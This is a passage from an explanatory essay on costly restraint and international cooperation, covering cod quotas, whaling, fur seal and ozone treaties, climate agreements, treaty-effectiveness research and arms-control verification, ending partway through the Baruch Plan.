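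The moratorium was planned for two years but lasted until 2024, although some small inshore fisheries continued in most years. Canada reopened the commercial fishery with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 in 2025, according to Sustainable Fisheries UW. In June 2026 it announced that it would raise the quota again to 59,000, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026).

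The latest assessment puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a 70 per cent chance that it is in the "healthy zone". But the department has repeatedly lowered its estimate of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch, which also lowers the boundaries of its zones. It acknowledges that the stock's official status has therefore tended to improve more than the amount of fish alone would justify.

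Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) goes further and denies any meaningful increase in the number of cod. That is hard to reconcile with the department's estimates, which rise from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. But the campaign group has reason to distrust the estimates. Fishermen have returned fewer tags from marked fish than the recorded catches would imply, and the department left the recent tagging data out of its model because they made the results unstable.

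Once other catches are added, total removals in 2026 will exceed 65,000 tonnes, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). If yearly catches stay at about that level, the department calculates a 44 per cent chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 per cent chance that it will be back in the "critical zone". The government is taking a real risk, but a much smaller one than in 1989, when the quota was more than half of the spawning stock as estimated in 1992. The 2026 quota is about 11 per cent of the spawning stock.

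### Whales: a quota that rewarded speed

The whaling nations had a limit on their total catch decades before the cod fleets did. In 1946 they signed a convention that created the International Whaling Commission, which set a single quota for the Antarctic hunt of about 16,000 "blue whale units" a season. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. For years the commission did not divide the quota between countries, so every fleet hunted until the combined catch reached the limit and the season closed.

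This gave each fleet a reason to hunt quickly. A captain who spared a whale did not reduce the total catch, because another ship would use that part of the quota. Companies bought more and faster catcher boats, and the season shrank from about four months just after the war to about two by the mid-1950s. Owners then resisted a lower quota because their expensive ships stood idle for most of the year.

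The unit also did harm because it lumped the species together, so crews could rely mainly on the more numerous fin whales and still kill blue whales whenever they met them. By later estimates, Antarctic blue whales fell from more than 200,000 before industrial whaling to a few hundred in the early 1970s. Whales breed slowly, so they fit Clark's case better than cod do, and he used the blue whale as an example. Even a sole owner might have hunted them heavily, though probably with fewer ships.

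In 1962, five countries agreed to divide the Antarctic quota. This removed much of the reason to race, and a country could now sell its share along with its ships. But the total quota was still too high, and nobody could tell whether countries were keeping to their shares, because the inspectors on each factory ship came from the ship's own country. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian scientists revealed that its fleets had concealed catches of about 180,000 whales over three decades. In the southern hemisphere, they had killed some 48,000 humpbacks and reported fewer than 3,000. Soviet fleets had to meet state production targets, and their crews earned bonuses for exceeding them, so they had little reason to stop even when the market for whale products was poor.

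In 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 seasons. Most of the countries in favour had no whaling industry, so they gave up little. Some had joined the commission only recently. Britain, once a leading whaling nation, had stopped whaling in the Antarctic in 1963, when it was no longer profitable. Vegetable oils and petroleum products had replaced whale oil in most of its uses.

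Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Iceland did have something to lose. The convention let any member exempt itself by objecting. Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union objected, while Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to. The United States threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters, which were worth far more to Japan than its whaling, and Japan withdrew its objection. The United States soon gave those fish to its own fleet anyway. Japan continued to catch whales under an exemption for scientific research, and left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway had resumed in 1993 and Iceland in 2006.

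The moratorium stopped most of the remaining commercial whaling and kept other countries from resuming it as the whales recovered. Many humpback populations have since grown strongly. But most of the decline in whaling had happened before the vote, because whales had become scarce and demand for whale products had fallen.

### Fur seals: paying the hunters to stay ashore

Northern fur seals spend most of the year at sea but breed on a few islands. In the early twentieth century the main colonies belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. The island owners could kill only young males on land, which did little harm to the herd because one bull mates with many females. Canadian and Japanese crews shot seals in open water, where they couldn't easily tell the sexes apart. They killed many nursing mothers, whose pups then starved on shore, and many of the seals they shot sank before anyone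 could recover them, so several seals died for each skin taken at sea.

An earlier attempt to limit sealing at sea had failed because it left out Japan. In 1893 an international tribunal ruled that the United States did not own the seals once they left its waters, and set a closed season and a protected zone around the American islands. These rules bound only the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs. Japanese schooners could still hunt where Canadian ones could not, and the herd continued to shrink.

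In July 1911 Britain, Japan, Russia and the United States signed a convention that banned their citizens from sealing at sea across the North Pacific, with an exception for indigenous hunters using traditional methods. The countries that owned the islands where the seals bred compensated the others with sealskins.

| Owner of the islands | Share of skins given away each year | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
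| United States | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan | 70% |
| Russia | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan | 70% |
| Japan | 10% each to Canada, Russia and the United States | 70% |

If the United States took 20,000 skins, for example, Canada and Japan received 3,000 each without sending out a ship. The United States also paid each government $200,000 in advance, which it could recover from later deliveries. The advance mattered because the herd was so small in 1911 that a share of the skins was worth little.

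The island owners could afford these payments because the ban ended so much waste. A herd that no longer lost its breeding females could supply more skins than before, enough for every party to have a share. A country that left the agreement and returned to sealing at sea would have lost its share of the others' skins, and its rivals could then have started hunting at sea again too. It would also have had trouble selling its catch, because the parties closed their ports to ships engaged in sealing at sea and refused to import skins without an official mark from one of the islands. London was the centre of the sealskin trade, so these rules deterred outsiders as well. The penalties would have begun within a season or so, soon enough to matter even at a high discount rate.

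The American herd grew from roughly 200,000 animals around 1911 to well over a million by the 1940s. Japan left the agreement in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating its fish, but the same countries made a similar one in 1957, with Canada and the Soviet Union now signing for themselves. It lasted until 1984, when the United States Senate did not approve an extension, largely because of opposition to any killing of seals. The herd had begun to decline again by then. From 1956 the United States had killed large numbers of females, believing that a smaller herd would be more productive.

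### Were these cases of costly restraint?

The five questions give different answers for the three cases, and for whaling the answers also depend on the country.

| | Canada's cod quota, 1989 | Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Fur seal convention, 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a gain within reach? | Yes: 110,000 tonnes above the scientific advice | For the few countries still whaling | Yes, for Canadian and Japanese sealers |
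| Did the actor know it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could a rival take it? | Only in part, since Canada controlled most of the stock | Yes, on the high seas | Yes |
| Did the benefit come later, or to others? | Later, had Canada accepted the advice | Later, and largely to people who valued living whales | Later, though payments began at once |
| Was the actor compelled or paid? | No | Japan acted under an American threat | Yes, in skins and cash |

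Canada did not restrain its cod fishing in 1989, although it was in a better position to do so than most rivals are. The government could expect to benefit if the stock recovered, but the workers who would lose their jobs that year could not be sure of ever sharing in that benefit. Iceland came closest to accepting a loss through restraint when it decided not to object to the whaling moratorium, but it too faced American pressure, and it did not keep to that decision permanently.

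The sealing nations achieved the most, by making restraint profitable. Their solution would be hard to copy for cod. Killing a seal on land reduced the herd much less than killing one at sea, so moving the hunt to land produced a gain that the parties could share almost immediately. A cod caught by any fleet reduces the stock by the same amount, so shifting the catch between fleets produces no such gain. Rebuilding the stock would have required somebody to catch fewer fish for years, and any payment for this would have had to come from taxpayers or from the hope of larger catches later.

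## Making it costly to stay outside a treaty: ozone and climate

The fur seal convention needed only four signatures, but a treaty to protect the atmosphere needs many more because nearly every country emits the gases that damage it. A country that stays outside the treaty still benefits from it, and nobody can force a government to join or remain. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that such a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, and he modeled how large it can grow.

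### Why a treaty may stop at three members

Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Each can pay 2.5 to cut its emissions, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country will act alone, because it would pay 2.5 for a benefit of 1. If all 100 cut their emissions, each pays 2.5 and receives 100, a net gain of 97.5.

The model has three stages (Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides, 2021). Countries first choose whether to join a treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut, and finally each outsider decides for itself. Outsiders never cut, because each would lose 1.5 by doing so. Members cut only if there are enough of them for each to gain at least as much from their combined cuts as its own cut costs. If a cut costs a country c and brings every country a benefit of b, the minimum number of members is c/b, rounded up. Here c/b is 2.5, so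 the treaty needs three members.

| Members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 97.5 | – | 99 |

With three members, no country gains by leaving. If one left, the other two would each pay 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop cutting, and the country that left would get nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider gains by joining either, because it would net 1.5 as a fourth member and already gets 3 outside. Economists call these two conditions internal and external stability, and *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still uses them as a test. At any larger size, a member gains by leaving. The three-member treaty brings the world a total gain of 292.5, about 3 per cent of the 9,750 that full cooperation would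 bring.

The 100 countries could not hold a full treaty together by threatening to abandon it if anyone left, because nobody would believe the threat. After one departure, the other 99 would still net 96.5 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping. In the repeated game between two fleets, by contrast, a fleet lost nothing when it responded to cheating by no longer holding back.

Raising the cost of a cut makes the stable treaty larger but doesn't increase each member's net gain. If a cut costs 40.5, the treaty has 41 members, and each still nets only 0.5. The model crudely assumes that all countries are identical, and later authors have relaxed this assumption. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw found that large treaties can form among countries that differ, but only if they include countries that contribute little.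 *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* shows that adding trade to the model can also make the stable treaty much larger. However, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) write in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that self-enforcing agreements of this type typically improve very little on having no treaty. People in experiments often cooperate more than such models predict, so the figure of three members indicates a risk and is not a forecast of how many countries will join.

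### Adding a trade ban

Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each lost trading partner leaves a country 0.05 worse off. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins them still loses 1.5 by cutting emissions, but it keeps its trade with the k members, worth 0.05k. If that were the only effect on trade, a country would at least break even by joining once 30 others had joined.

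The ban also hurts the countries that impose it. A country that joins gives up its trade with the 99 − k countries still outside. Joining therefore pays only if

0.05k − 0.05(99 − k) ≥ 1.5,

which requires at least 65 other members. Below that number every country prefers to stay out, and above it every country prefers to join. Once all 100 are in, nobody loses any trade. As with the penalty on the fishing fleets, the result is a stag hunt, here with a tipping point that the first members have to reach somehow.

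Barrett and Dannenberg describe a simple way to get enough countries to sign. The treaty takes effect only when the number of signatories passes the tipping point. Signing early is then safe, because the treaty binds no one if too few others follow.

### How the ozone treaty changed the payoffs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Jehn (2026) considers ozone depletion an especially hard collective action problem, because ozone is invisible and the damage builds up slowly. He credits individual scientists with first pushing for action, followed by environmental groups and the United Nations Environment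 Programme (UNEP). A few countries, including Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden, led by example.

The payoffs were unusually favourable, at least for rich countries. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the ozone treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, and that making the same cuts alone would still bring it $1,373 billion. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths far into the future, so the figures depend heavily on how one values and discounts those lives. But even one-fiftieth of the estimated benefit of acting alone would have exceeded the cost. In terms of the model, b was larger than c for the United States, so it had reason to act whatever other countries did.

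Poorer countries used few CFCs but wanted cheap refrigerators, and China and India could have built enough factories to offset much of the rich countries' cuts in CFCs. The negotiators also had to worry that manufacturers would move to countries outside the treaty.

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and the parties later tightened this to a complete phase-out. Four of its provisions changed what countries stood to gain or lose.

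- Parties banned imports of CFCs from non-parties, then exports to them, and later imports of products such as refrigerators that contained CFCs. Imposing these bans was in the parties' own interest, because it kept factories from moving abroad and protected the market for substitutes.
- The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret this as a threshold chosen with the tipping point in mind. They cite a study by Wagner (2015), which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.
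- Developing countries with low consumption received a grace period of ten years. They could continue to use CFCs for a while without having to stay outside the treaty to do so.
- From 1990 a Multilateral Fund, financed by rich countries, paid the extra cost of switching to substitutes. Its initial budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had done so by 1992.

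Barrett warns against giving the payments too much credit for the treaty's success. Someone had to ensure that rich countries paid, so the fund moved the free-rider problem from cutting emissions to contributing money. The sealing nations had handed over skins from a herd that had grown because of their restraint, whereas taxpayers financed the ozone fund. Rich countries had good reason to pay, because Chinese and Indian emissions would have damaged the ozone layer over rich countries too. The trade bans also made it costly for the recipients to refuse to join.

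Substitutes cost less than many firms had feared. Spray-can makers could use hydrocarbons, and some electronics companies found they could stop cleaning circuit boards with CFCs. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the gases endangered health by destroying ozone, but it argued that no such evidence existed yet. It funded research into substitutes, but cut the funding sharply in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to impose new rules. DuPont and other firms also formed a lobby called the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

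In September 1986 the alliance, and then DuPont, accepted the idea of an international limit on the growth of production, though DuPont still opposed rules that would bind only American firms. In early March 1988, three US senators asked the company to honour its 1975 promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, aiming to finish by the end of the century.

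This timing is the best evidence that the company changed its mind because of the science. When Heckert wrote his letter, the treaty already existed and was going to create a market for substitutes. The main change over the next three weeks was in the scientific evidence.

A less generous explanation is that DuPont feared lawsuits. It had publicly promised to stop selling CFCs if the evidence was good enough, so if it had continued after the panel's report, it would have had trouble defending itself in court against skin-cancer patients. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

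Maxwell and Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to profit from restrictions on CFCs. CFCs had become a commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would be more expensive and harder to make, which favoured large firms with good laboratories, but they could sell only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. This explains why DuPont lost interest in substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely, and why it wanted rules that also bound its foreign rivals. It does not explain the chairman's refusal in early March 1988. Other companies were also developing substitutes, so DuPont could not count on dominating the new market.

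These motives are compatible. The treaty probably made a phase-out affordable, and the panel's report determined when DuPont announced one. Over more than a decade, the company gave up a business that provided only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. Rivals could not easily have taken the sales it gave up, since the treaty limited everyone's production. DuPont's phase-out therefore falls well short of costly restraint in the full sense, and the company had mostly resisted until it had some assurance about its competitors.

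### Illegal CFC-11 and the recovery of the ozone layer

The parties had agreed to end CFC production for nearly all uses worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Their measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

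The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies acknowledged using the banned gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace roughly half of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China were back to their level from before the increase, and global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year.

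This was a slow success for the treaty. The illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone reported it, and scientists could locate part of it only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. They never established where the rest of the increase came from.

Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that many people credit the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. In a 2022 scientific assessment, UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, nearly 80 years after negotiators signed the treaty. The trade bans would have hurt a country outside the treaty within a few years, so they could sway even a government that cared little about benefits decades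 away.

### Kyoto and Paris: what leaving cost

Climate negotiators had the ozone treaty as a model but did not copy its trade bans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, but none on those of developing countries. Soon afterwards, Barrett criticised the negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting how to enforce them or attract members.

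| | Montreal | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The parties together | The parties together, for industrialised countries | Each country for itself |
| What does an outsider lose? | Trade in the controlled chemicals and some products | Access to trading in emission credits | Influence and reputation |
| Who left or stayed out? | Nobody in the long run | The United States never ratified; Canada left | The United States left twice |

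Kyoto was also a much worse deal for the United States than the ozone treaty. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would cost the country about $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. Before Kyoto was adopted, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy. The Clinton administration signed Kyoto but never submitted it for ratification, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

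Canada ratified Kyoto, but its emissions rose far above its limit. In 2011 it announced that it would leave, and its environment minister said staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30 per cent, but it could avoid this by leaving the treaty or refusing a new limit. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new limits without leaving. The amendment that set the second round of limits took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

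Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports on its progress. Almost every country joined because joining required so little. But Barrett told Inside Climate News that countries want assurance that others will contribute, and he thinks Paris fails to provide it. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, although the rules delayed its exit until November 2020. It rejoined under President Biden in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records. Earlier that month, Trump had also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention that Paris is based on. No other party had to restrict trade with the United States in response.

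According to UNEP's Emissions Gap Report 2025, the world emitted the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than the year before. Current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and warming would still reach 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully met their pledges. The parties to the Paris Agreement had agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Limiting warming to 2°C would require cutting emissions to about 35 per cent below their 2019 level by 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of about 15 per cent.

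### Did the climate treaties reduce emissions at all?

Emissions might have been higher still without the treaties. A conference paper, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, tests this by comparing each participating country with a weighted average of non-participants whose past emissions followed a similar path. It finds no measurable effect of Kyoto or Paris. An earlier study by Nada Maamoun (2019) used a similar method and found that Kyoto had reduced emissions in countries with binding targets by about 7 per cent, so the question is not settled. Neither comparison can fully capture benefits that spread to non-participants. If a treaty encourages a participating country to develop a cheaper solar panel and non-participants buy it, their emissions also fall and the measured difference shrinks.

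The conference paper also examines the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These gases had replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone, but they warm the climate strongly. Using the same methods that detected no effect for Kyoto and Paris, the paper finds a sharp fall in HFC emissions among Kigali's participants. This makes it less likely that the methods are too weak to detect an effect.

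The paper attributes the difference to how each treaty punishes defection. Countries can refuse to trade with a defector without harming anyone else, but if they retaliate by increasing their own emissions, they harm everyone, including countries that kept their promises. Trade restrictions can therefore support a large treaty, whereas threats to raise emissions can't, for the same reason that the 99 countries in the model would not carry out their threat. But HFCs are also much easier to give up than coal and oil, because relatively few firms make them and those firms had substitutes to sell. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to Kigali's enforcement.

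American politics followed the same pattern. Trump signed a law to reduce HFCs in 2020, the year his first withdrawal from Paris took effect, and the Senate approved Kigali by a large majority in 2022 (Rabe, 2026). The United States then worked with its allies to stop smuggling of the banned chemicals. Rabe also discusses several threats to Kigali's survival, so this support may not last.

Barrett had proposed something similar in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases, so that each agreement could use whatever enforcement suited the industry involved. This approach is attractive for gases like HFCs, but it leaves the largest problem, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, as difficult as before.

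### Clean energy that pays for itself

Some of the progress since the Paris Agreement required little sacrifice from the countries that made it. When governments adopted the agreement, forecasters expected between 3 and 3.5°C of warming. The 2025 report projects 2.8°C under current policies. Cheaper renewable energy explains part of the improvement. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91 per cent of the renewable capacity added in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. A country that builds solar farms because they are the cheapest source of power will probably keep building them whether or not its rivals remain in the agreement.

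Germany and China paid to make renewable technology cheap. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar and wind power, and by the mid-2010s its electricity customers were paying more than €20 billion a year in surcharges to support them. China subsidised the factories that made solar panels. Both countries hoped to build profitable industries, but much of the benefit went to other countries, which could later buy the panels at a fraction of the price. A few large contributors were enough to make the technology cheap, whereas limiting total emissions requires most of the big emitters to take part. But cheap renewable power does little about methane from cattle, and so far it has mainly met growing demand and has not brought total emissions down.

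### Nordhaus's climate club

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed copying the ozone treaty's penalties more directly. Members of a "climate club" would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to attract most of the world to a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. A price of $100 was much harder to sustain, because a country could save more by staying out than it would lose from the tariff.

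Barrett and Dannenberg object that Nordhaus assumed outsiders would agree in advance not to retaliate. They don't find such a promise credible, because a country facing a new tariff usually gains by imposing one of its own. If outsiders retaliate, a club may still succeed, but its tipping point always comes after more than half of the other countries have joined. A government that thinks every other country is as likely to join as not will therefore find it safer to stay out.

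They tested this with students at two German universities, playing in groups of five. Each student could contribute to a public good, and the group could choose to link trade to these contributions. If it did, contributors and non-contributors imposed tariffs on each other. A student then earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did so when trade was very valuable, but only if all four did when it was less valuable.

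In some groups, a single player could impose linkage on everyone. When trade was more valuable, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 of those coordinated well. When trade was less valuable, all 20 tried it but fewer than half succeeded. In other groups, linkage required three or four votes, depending on the value of trade, and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Almost all the groups that adopted linkage this way succeeded, but a quarter of those with less valuable trade never adopted it. Overall, players earned more under the voting rule. The results support the ozone treaty's rule that it would take effect only once enough countries had joined, and suggest that a few countries that start a club alone risk a trade war.

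The threat of trade restrictions is also harder to carry out for fossil fuels. The ozone treaty restricted trade in a small group of chemicals and products, but almost everything that countries trade takes energy to make. A tariff on all of it would cost the club's own consumers a great deal, and Barrett warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to work might be neither credible nor legitimate. The European Union has started with a narrower measure, a carbon border charge that since January 2026 has applied to imports of a few goods, such as steel, cement and fertiliser, based on the emissions from making them. The charge protects European producers from competitors that pay no carbon price, but it does not punish a country for its overall emissions.

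### Do treaties with penalties work better?

Ozone and climate are only two cases. In 2022, a team led by Steven Hoffman, a scholar of international law and health, published a much broader study of the effects of treaties. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured these effects, Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

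Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. They found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In these areas, treaties that provided for enforcement did better. Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also seemed to have more effect, as Olson's theory of groups would predict.

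The team had said in its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by their enforcement mechanisms. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported only the one that supported their conclusion. But several features of the evidence weaken that conclusion.

To combine studies of different outcomes, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small dataset. When several studies together show no significant effect, the treaty may have failed, or the studies may have been too few or too imprecise to detect its success.

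Governments also choose which treaties to join. If those that sign would have behaved well anyway, comparing them with those that don't will make the treaty look more effective than it is. If repressive governments sign human rights treaties to improve their image, the treaties will look useless or harmful. Poirier and Hoffman suggest this is one reason the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to make matters worse. Political scientists have argued for years about how to correct for such choices. PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects* summarises one dispute, in which Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied to von Stein that treaties can change what states do as well as attract those already inclined to comply.

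The same difficulty affects the result on enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they intend to keep. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort. Their evidence does not justify so strong a conclusion, although the cases of ozone and climate also lend it some support.

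Trade treaties worked whether or not they included formal enforcement. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest this is probably because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can answer a partner's tariff with its own without harming anyone else. Whether a treaty includes a penalty may matter less than whether a country can avoid it by leaving. Kyoto had enforcement in Poirier's sense, because a committee could penalise members for exceeding their limits, but Canada escaped the penalty by withdrawing. Leaving the ozone treaty would not have avoided its trade bans, because they applied to countries outside it.

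## Checking that rivals comply: agreements to limit weapons

A penalty deters cheating only if somebody notices the cheating. Foam manufacturers in eastern China used banned CFC-11 for about five years before anyone reported it, and the ozone treaty survived because a few years of extra emissions did limited damage. But a country that secretly builds weapons for five years may be able to defeat the rivals that trusted it. Governments negotiating limits on weapons therefore argue about verification as well as the limits.

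### Why slow detection undoes an agreement

The condition for lasting cooperation between the two fleets extends to any delay in detection. Suppose the other fleet needs n rounds to notice the cheating. The cheat then gets T (5) for n rounds and P (1) ever after. If w is again the weight on the next round, this is worth

T(1 + w + … + wⁿ⁻¹) + P(wⁿ + wⁿ⁺¹ + …), or [T(1 − wⁿ) + Pwⁿ]/(1 − w).

Complying brings R (3) in every round, or R/(1 − w), which is at least as much when

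wⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the fleets' payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5, so the weight they need rises with the delay.

| Rounds before detection | Lowest weight at which complying pays | Highest yearly discount rate, if a round is a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 3.5% |

Slower detection gives a cheating government more rounds of profit and postpones its punishment. At a weight of 0.6, complying is worth 7.5. Cheating is worth 6.5 if the other side notices after one round and 8.9 if it notices after two, so the government would break the agreement only in the second case.

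Inspectors don't have to be certain of catching a cheat. Suppose they notice each round of cheating with probability q. Cheating for one round gains 2 now, but if inspectors notice, the cheat loses 2 in every later round, which is equivalent to losing 2w/(1 − w) now. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if q is at least (1 − w)/w. When w is 0.9, a detection probability of about 11 per cent per round is enough.

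Weapons are harder to control than this suggests, because a successful cheat may become too strong to punish. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this with two states. In each period one of them can pay a cost k for a probability λ of acquiring a new weapon. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let S be the reward for compliance that the cheat forfeits once exposed, and G the amount by which it would be better off with the weapon than under punishment. Leaving out discounting over one short period, the state keeps the deal if

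[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

If S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the other state must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, it must detect at least seven in eight. Weapons that take years to build are therefore easier to limit than those a state can produce quickly. A limit of 100 nuclear warheads also needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter much less to a rival that has 100 of its own.

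### When inspection gives away secrets

A state could prove that it was complying with an arms agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman calculate that if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also see how to attack the base. No agreement is possible if detecting cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow.

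Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it hoped to resume them later. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the two countries would have avoided the war if inspections had posed no danger to his rule. That is a bold claim, because the US government already wanted him gone, but the case shows that refusing to admit inspectors is poor evidence of cheating.

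The conflict between inspection and secrecy is milder when the banned activity takes place far from other secrets. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without seeing the rest of a country's defences. But assembling a bomb from that material takes little space, so inspectors might have to search many military bases to rule it out.

### The Baruch Plan: who disarms first?

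In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was trying to build them. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed giving a United Nations authority control of the world's uranium and of every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The committee did not trust inspections alone. If only the authority could lawfully run such plants, finding any other would prove cheating, and inspectors would not have to guess what its owner intended. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

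Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version in June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan.

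| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| What happens early on? | The authority surveys uranium supplies, including those of the Soviet Union | Countries ban atomic weapons |
| When do American bombs go? | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who checks? | An authority that owns or manages dangerous plants | A committee under the Security Council |
| Who punishes? | The United Nations, without a veto | Each country under its own laws, with the veto intact |

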